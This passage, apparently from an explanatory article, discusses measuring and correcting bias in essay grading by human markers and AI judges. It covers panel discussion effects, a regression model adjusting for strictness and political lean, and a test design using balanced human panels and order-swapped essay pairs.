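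Discussion reduced the agreement gap without improving accuracy. After debate, copies of Claude in panels of three were right 97.1% of the time if they held the true belief and 3.9% if they held the false one, a gap of 93 points. After discussion, the figures were 84.7% and 15.3%, a gap of 69 points. The judges relied less on their own beliefs, but many adopted someone else's. Feng and colleagues similarly found that panels of different models were usually more consistent than their best member, while discussions between copies of one model often made verdicts less consistent.

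### Correcting the scores afterwards

If several markers grade a few of the same essays, a statistician can adjust for differences in strictness with a simple model:

mark = α + βq + error

where q is the quality of the essay, α is the marker's general generosity and β is how much the marker rewards better work. In the large politics course where graders disagreed so much, a student's rank from one grader differed by an average of 22.5 places out of 135 from their rank based on all three. In simulations with the real grades, having all three mark just one exam in common usually halved this error, mainly because one grader was consistently stricter.

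This correction would barely change political bias. In the earlier example, the left-wing rater gave the two essays 5.0 and 3.4 (an average of 4.2), and the right-wing rater gave them 3.6 and 4.4 (an average of 4.0). Adjusting for strictness would add 0.2 to both of the right-wing rater's marks, but the agreement gap would still be 1.2 points.

To correct for politics, the model needs another term:

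mark = α + βq + λs + error

Here s is ½ for a left-wing essay and −½ for a right-wing one, and λ is the marker's lean to the left. The markers need to mark some of the same essays, including essays from both sides. A statistician can then estimate how far apart the markers' leans are, but can't tell which marker is closer to neutral without a further assumption, such as that the two sides are equally biased.

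The same method works for an AI judge if a balanced panel of people marks some of the same essays. In the example, the model scored the left-wing essay 4.8 and the right-wing one 3.9. That difference of 0.9 is 0.5 points further to the left than the panel's difference of 0.4. Subtracting 0.25 from the first score and adding 0.25 to the second gives 4.55 and 4.15, which matches the panel's difference.

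A real correction would be more complicated. Someone would have to decide which side each essay is on, and many essays are on neither. A correction estimated from essays on taxation could make marks on climate essays more biased if the model leans the other way on climate. The school would also have to re-estimate the correction whenever it changed the model or the prompt. It may be hard to explain to a student why their essay lost a quarter of a point for being left-wing, even if the adjustment makes the marks fairer overall.

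### A test before using an AI judge

A school or company can find out whether it needs any of these remedies by testing the judge on its own material. A school that wants a model to mark political essays, for example, could start by collecting pairs of essays that take opposite sides but have similar structure, length and evidence. Some pairs should be good and others poor, and they should cover the topics that students will write about. The essays in a pair can't match perfectly, so people have to rate them too.

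The human raters should include equal numbers from each side of every topic, not just equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. They should use the same marking guide as the model and rate the essays with names removed. Their scores give an estimate of the fair difference within each pair.

The model should then mark every essay separately, with the exact prompt the school plans to use. The school can repeat some of the marking with different author labels and slightly different wording to see whether the scores change.

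A model that compares essays directly has to judge each pair in both orders. Suppose that, out of 100 equally good pairs, it prefers the left-wing essay in both orders 40 times, the right-wing essay in both orders 20 times, and whichever comes first 40 times. A test that always put the left-wing essay first would show it winning 80 to 20. Testing both orders shows that half of those 80 wins came from position, and that the model still favours the left by two to one when the order doesn't change its verdict.

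The number of pairs the school needs depends on the smallest lean it wants to detect. If the difference between the model's preference and the panel's varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of one point, 100 pairs give a margin of error of about 0.2 points, which is enough to detect an overall lean of half a point. But if the 100 pairs are made up of ten pairs on each of ten topics, the margin for each topic is about 0.6 points, so the school could miss a half-point lean on any one of them.

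If the test finds a lean, the school can try a remedy and run the test again on new pairs. It should also check the gap between the marks for good and poor essays. A new prompt that halves both the lean and this gap has mostly moved every mark towards the middle.
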